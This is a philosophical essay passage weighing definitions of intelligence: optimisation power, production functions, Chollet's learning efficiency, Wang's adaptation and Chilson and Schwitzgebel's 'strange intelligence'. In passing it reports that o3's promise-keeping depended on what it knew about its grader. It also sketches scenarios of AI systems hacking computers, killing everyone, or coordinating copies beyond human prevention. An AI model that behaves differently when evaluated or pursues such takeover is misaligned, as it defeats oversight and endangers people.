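Hanson accepted that resources matter but thought that dividing results by resources made little sense. He suggested using a production function instead, which economists use to describe how much output a producer gets from each combination of inputs. For example, one restaurant owner might make £20,000 a year from an investment of £50,000 and £30,000 from £500,000. Another might make £5,000 from the smaller sum and £100,000 from the larger. The first owner does better with little money and the second with a lot. A production function records both facts, while a single ratio of profit to investment would leave one out.

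In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky concedes that dividing by resources is "a very naive method". He suggests that we may only be able to say which of two systems does better with the same resources, without giving either a score. That would leave the two owners unranked, which seems right. He also sees a problem for Hanson, because a production function needs some way to value its inputs and outputs. Market prices do this for flour and ovens, but they work less well for ideas, since a second copy of an essay adds almost nothing to the value of the first.

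If authority counts as a resource, it can explain much of what Stalin did in office, because many people with the same army and police could have forced others to dig a canal. It doesn't explain his rise to power, since he was a cobbler's son who began without an army or police. Luck may account for part of that rise. When thousands of ambitious people compete for one position, somebody gets it, however skilled they are. An optimiser has to succeed reliably, and nobody can rerun Stalin's life to see how often he would have gained power. AI systems are easier to test for reliability, because a tester can start a thousand copies with the same money and goal.

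### Can a system be intelligent without optimising?

If intelligence required getting results, some people would seem less intelligent than they are. A cosmologist can understand how galaxies form without being able to move one, and a paralysed person may follow a conversation without being able to join in. Block discusses a similar problem for definitions based on behaviour and separates dispositions from capacities. A disposition is what a system would do in given circumstances, while a capacity is what it would do if certain internal conditions also held, such as working muscles or a wish to cooperate.

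The same change fixes the definition based on optimisation. The cosmologist could use their knowledge to decide where to point a telescope, and the paralysed person could answer questions if a device read signals from their brain. It may be hard to tell from outside that a system has such a capacity, as with a chess computer that has no screen and looks like any other metal box until someone opens it.

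The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in the 1950s that people seldom look for the best option. Instead, they take the first one that meets their standard for good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Suppose that one in 50 empty premises would suit a new restaurant. A cook who takes the first suitable one never finds out whether the next was better. This is not optimising under Carissimo and Korecki's definition, which requires the very best option. But compared with picking premises at random, the cook's choice scores at least 5.6 bits. Satisficing is therefore a counterexample only to the view that intelligence requires the strictest kind of optimisation. It often makes sense because it leaves more time for other work, such as planning the menu.

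Aiming at a goal can make it harder to reach, as Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved control programs for simulated robots in a maze. One method kept the programs whose robots finished closest to the goal, and it succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs. The maze had dead ends near the goal, and a robot had to move away from the goal to get out of them. Another method, novelty search, kept the programs whose robots finished in places unlike those that earlier robots had reached, regardless of where the goal was. It succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while choosing programs at random succeeded in 4.

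Novelty search still ranks programs and keeps the best, but it ranks them by how unusual their results are. Judged by its results in this maze, it was a strong optimiser for reaching the goal, although nothing in the procedure represented that goal. But when Lehman and Stanley left a gap in the outer wall, novelty search rarely reached the goal, because the robots could always find somewhere new outside. So the experiment is a good reason not to equate intelligence with heading straight for a target, but it doesn't show that intelligence is possible without optimisation.

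The choice of goals is a more serious gap. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, notes that solving problems is a different skill from finding and defining the problems worth solving. Choosing a problem is often just optimisation at a higher level, as when a biologist picks a research question because answering it might help to cure a disease. But some goals don't serve any further goal, and skill at reaching a goal doesn't show that it was worth having. Someone who brilliantly organises their life around owning the most bottle caps is clever, but few people would call them wise. Yudkowsky's definition covers cleverness but not wisdom. He accepts that being good at reaching a goal doesn't make the goal worthwhile, and warns that some powerful optimisers would steer the future towards outcomes that aren't good.

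Bruiger also argues that a tool has only the intelligence of whoever designs or uses it. Living organisms depend on their surroundings to stay alive, so things matter to them in a way that nothing matters to a machine. But an engineer who designs a bridge uses their own intelligence, even if the client decided where the bridge goes. A system can therefore have its own intelligence while working towards somebody else's goal.

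### Does everything optimise something?

Hanson also pointed out that we could explain any behaviour as optimising something unless we limit what counts as a preference. A stone in a field would be a perfect optimiser if its goal were to lie where it is. The definition would then be empty because it would apply to everything.

Yudkowsky replied that a supposed goal is justified only if it helps predict behaviour, and suggested testing this by message length. Suppose a stranger passes 20 junctions, each with a left and a right turn. A full record of the turns takes 20 bits. If the town has 256 possible destinations, naming one takes only 8 bits, and anyone with a map can then work out the direct route. Knowing that the stranger is going to the station also lets an observer predict a detour if a street is closed. If the stranger were wandering at random, the route would not match the direct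 route to any destination. An observer could still invent the goal of making exactly those 20 turns, but describing it would take 20 bits, as many as the full record.

The test also rules out the stone and the ball. Saying that a stone wants to lie still is no shorter than saying that it lies still, and predicts nothing more. Gravity and the shape of the bowl explain both where the ball stops and how it gets there. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a coin that always lands heads, which we can describe without saying that it wants to land that way. Talk of goals is most useful for systems like Deep Blue, where we can predict the result but not the steps that lead to it.

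A reader of that post noticed that an unlikely result isn't enough to show that something is optimising. Suppose a chess opponent is either a grandmaster or someone who moves at random, and plays a game that only one random player in 1,024 would equal. That game scores 10 bits. But if grandmasters play that badly in fewer than one game in 1,024, the game is evidence that the opponent was moving at random. An observer therefore has to compare how well each explanation predicts the result.

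Hanson remarked that the problem of unlimited preferences seems to cause little trouble in practice. According to Yudkowsky, this is because most things we call optimisers keep the same goals for longer than it takes to observe them, and similar things tend to have similar goals. These assumptions are less likely to hold for language models. In the promise test, whether OpenAI's o3 usually kept its word depended on what it had learned about its grader.

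As Yudkowsky acknowledges, this answer to the charge of emptiness has a drawback, because whether it is useful to describe something as having goals depends on what the observer knows. A mind that could predict every event in a person's brain might never need to mention what the person wanted. This dependence on the observer is reasonable in a rule about when to talk of goals, but awkward in a definition of intelligence, because people don't become less intelligent when somebody learns to predict them.

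### Learning as the mark of intelligence

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and skill levels, his formula is roughly:

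intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Suppose two cooks learn to use an unfamiliar oven equally well. In arbitrary units, the difficulty is 1 and each cook's prior knowledge is 1. One cook needs 1 unit of practice and scores 0.5, while the other needs 4 units and scores 0.2. A robot programmed at the factory to use that oven has much more prior knowledge of the task, so it scores much lower, even if it cooks better than both.

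Chollet's definition works well for Block's machine, which scores zero because its programmers had foreseen every conversation and it never has to generalise. The definition is harder to apply to language models, because researchers have to decide how much of a model's pretraining is relevant to a new task. It also has the odd implication that a surgeon who lost the ability to learn anything new would no longer be intelligent, even if they could still perform difficult operations.

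Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, also bases his definition of intelligence on adaptation. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited memory and processing power, has to respond in time, and must be open to tasks that nobody prepared it for. A program that sorts names perfectly isn't intelligent by this definition, because it already has all the knowledge and resources it needs. AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it isn't intelligent by Wang's definition either, because it assumes unlimited computing power.

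A toddler who keeps falling over but learns from each fall does meet Wang's conditions. This fits the common view that intelligence is what we use when we don't know what to do. But a system can adapt as well as its experience allows and still achieve very little, so Wang's definition is less useful for judging what a system could bring about.

Both definitions still involve optimisation. Chollet values gaining the most skill from the least experience, and Wang values making the best use of the resources a system has. They differ from Yudkowsky mainly in which resources they count and in giving no credit for skill that a system already has.

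### One scale or many?

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. This is close to Yudkowsky's definition, although the mention of information also excludes the ball. But in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they deny that systems can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. There are many kinds of goal and environment, and no correct way to weight them, so equally reasonable formulas might give the same system very different scores.

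Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that people don't. A system may solve a problem that has defeated experts and then make a mistake that no child would make. Researchers can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program gives it the wrong label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this error to an optical illusion, which fools people without showing that they lack intelligence, though some critics took it as proof that such programs understand nothing. They are equally cautious about successes. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but those tests were designed for people, and a high score doesn't show that a model has the other abilities that usually go with it in people.

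The argument is strong against any claim that an AI system is, say, twice as intelligent as a person. It is weaker if abilities rise and fall together, because a single number summarising them then loses little information. How far they do so in AI systems has to be measured. The argument also allows some comparisons, since a system that did better than people at every task would rank higher however the tasks were weighted. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their minds are built differently from AI.

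Choosing the weights also involves deciding what is valuable. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "most economically valuable work", which gives less importance to other kinds of work. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether an AI system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested asking a machine to walk into an unfamiliar home and make coffee. A system could pass either test and fail the other, and no experiment can show which matters more.

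Blili-Hamelin and his colleagues object to companies presenting such value judgements as purely technical decisions, not to the judgements themselves, and they want more people to have a say in them. Defining intelligence as optimisation still requires value judgements, because somebody has to choose the tasks and rank the outcomes, but it makes those choices easier to see. Once people agree on a task and a ranking, how well a system does is a matter of fact.

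### Three jobs for a definition

Much of the disagreement arises because people want a definition of intelligence for different purposes. A government preparing for advanced AI wants to predict what a system could do to the world. A company choosing between two systems wants to know which is better. A philosopher may want to know what it is to have a mind.

The concept of optimisation is most useful for predicting a system's effects. Yudkowsky argues that the idea of a powerful optimiser is all we need to discuss whether an AI system could greatly harm or benefit humanity. If a system breaks into computers across the internet, builds new technology and kills everyone, the harm is the same whether or not the system was "really" intelligent. A system that can hardly steer events won't do much good or harm, even if we call it intelligent.

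The first half of this argument is right, but the second half overlooks accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the update wasn't steering towards anything. An AI system that millions of people rely on could do similar damage through a single flaw in its behaviour. Predicting a system's effects also requires knowing what it is steering towards, and we can't infer that from its optimisation power.

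Efficiency matters less for predicting a system's effect on the world. Hanson's billionaire is a problem for a definition of intelligence, but the billionaire's money still helps predict whether the village will get a station. Similarly, a wasteful AI system with a huge data centre may affect the world more than an efficient one on a laptop. Patel expects automated companies to win through ordinary competition, and doubts that a single AI system will out-think everyone. One reader replied that thousands of nearly identical AI copies with a shared goal could find ways to reach it that people couldn't prevent. In both scenarios, the outcome depends on the total power to steer events, including money, computers and cooperation.

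Optimisation can rank systems on a stated task with equal resources, as in a programming contest. It can't rank them in general because, as Legg pointed out, bits don't measure difficulty. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gave an extreme example, in which a program has to produce a file of 10 million bits. If every bit must be the same, only two files qualify, so a success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a beginner could write the program. If the file has to play as a pleasant song, far more files qualify and the score is lower, even though the task is much harder. Someone choosing a system for familiar work should compare results on that work. If the work keeps changing, it is more useful to ask, as Chollet does, how quickly a system learns.

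Optimisation is not enough as an account of what a mind is. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not the quality that makes one person brighter than another. Yudkowsky instead wanted a definition that separates what a system does from how it does it, as engineers can measure lift without asking whether a wing has feathers. If thinking is like flying, any method that gets the results will do, but if it is more like being gold, a system could pass every everyday test and still not be thinking.

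Block's machine gives some reason to think that whether a system is intelligent depends at least partly on what happens inside it, much as being gold depends on what a thing is made of. Block would accept Martians with quite different brains as intelligent, and rules out only a system that does no more than repeat answers others prepared. In the real universe, a table of ready-made answers would be far too large to build, so efficient optimisation across many fields is good evidence that a system works things out for itself. It doesn't settle whether working things out amounts to understanding, which Floridi denies.
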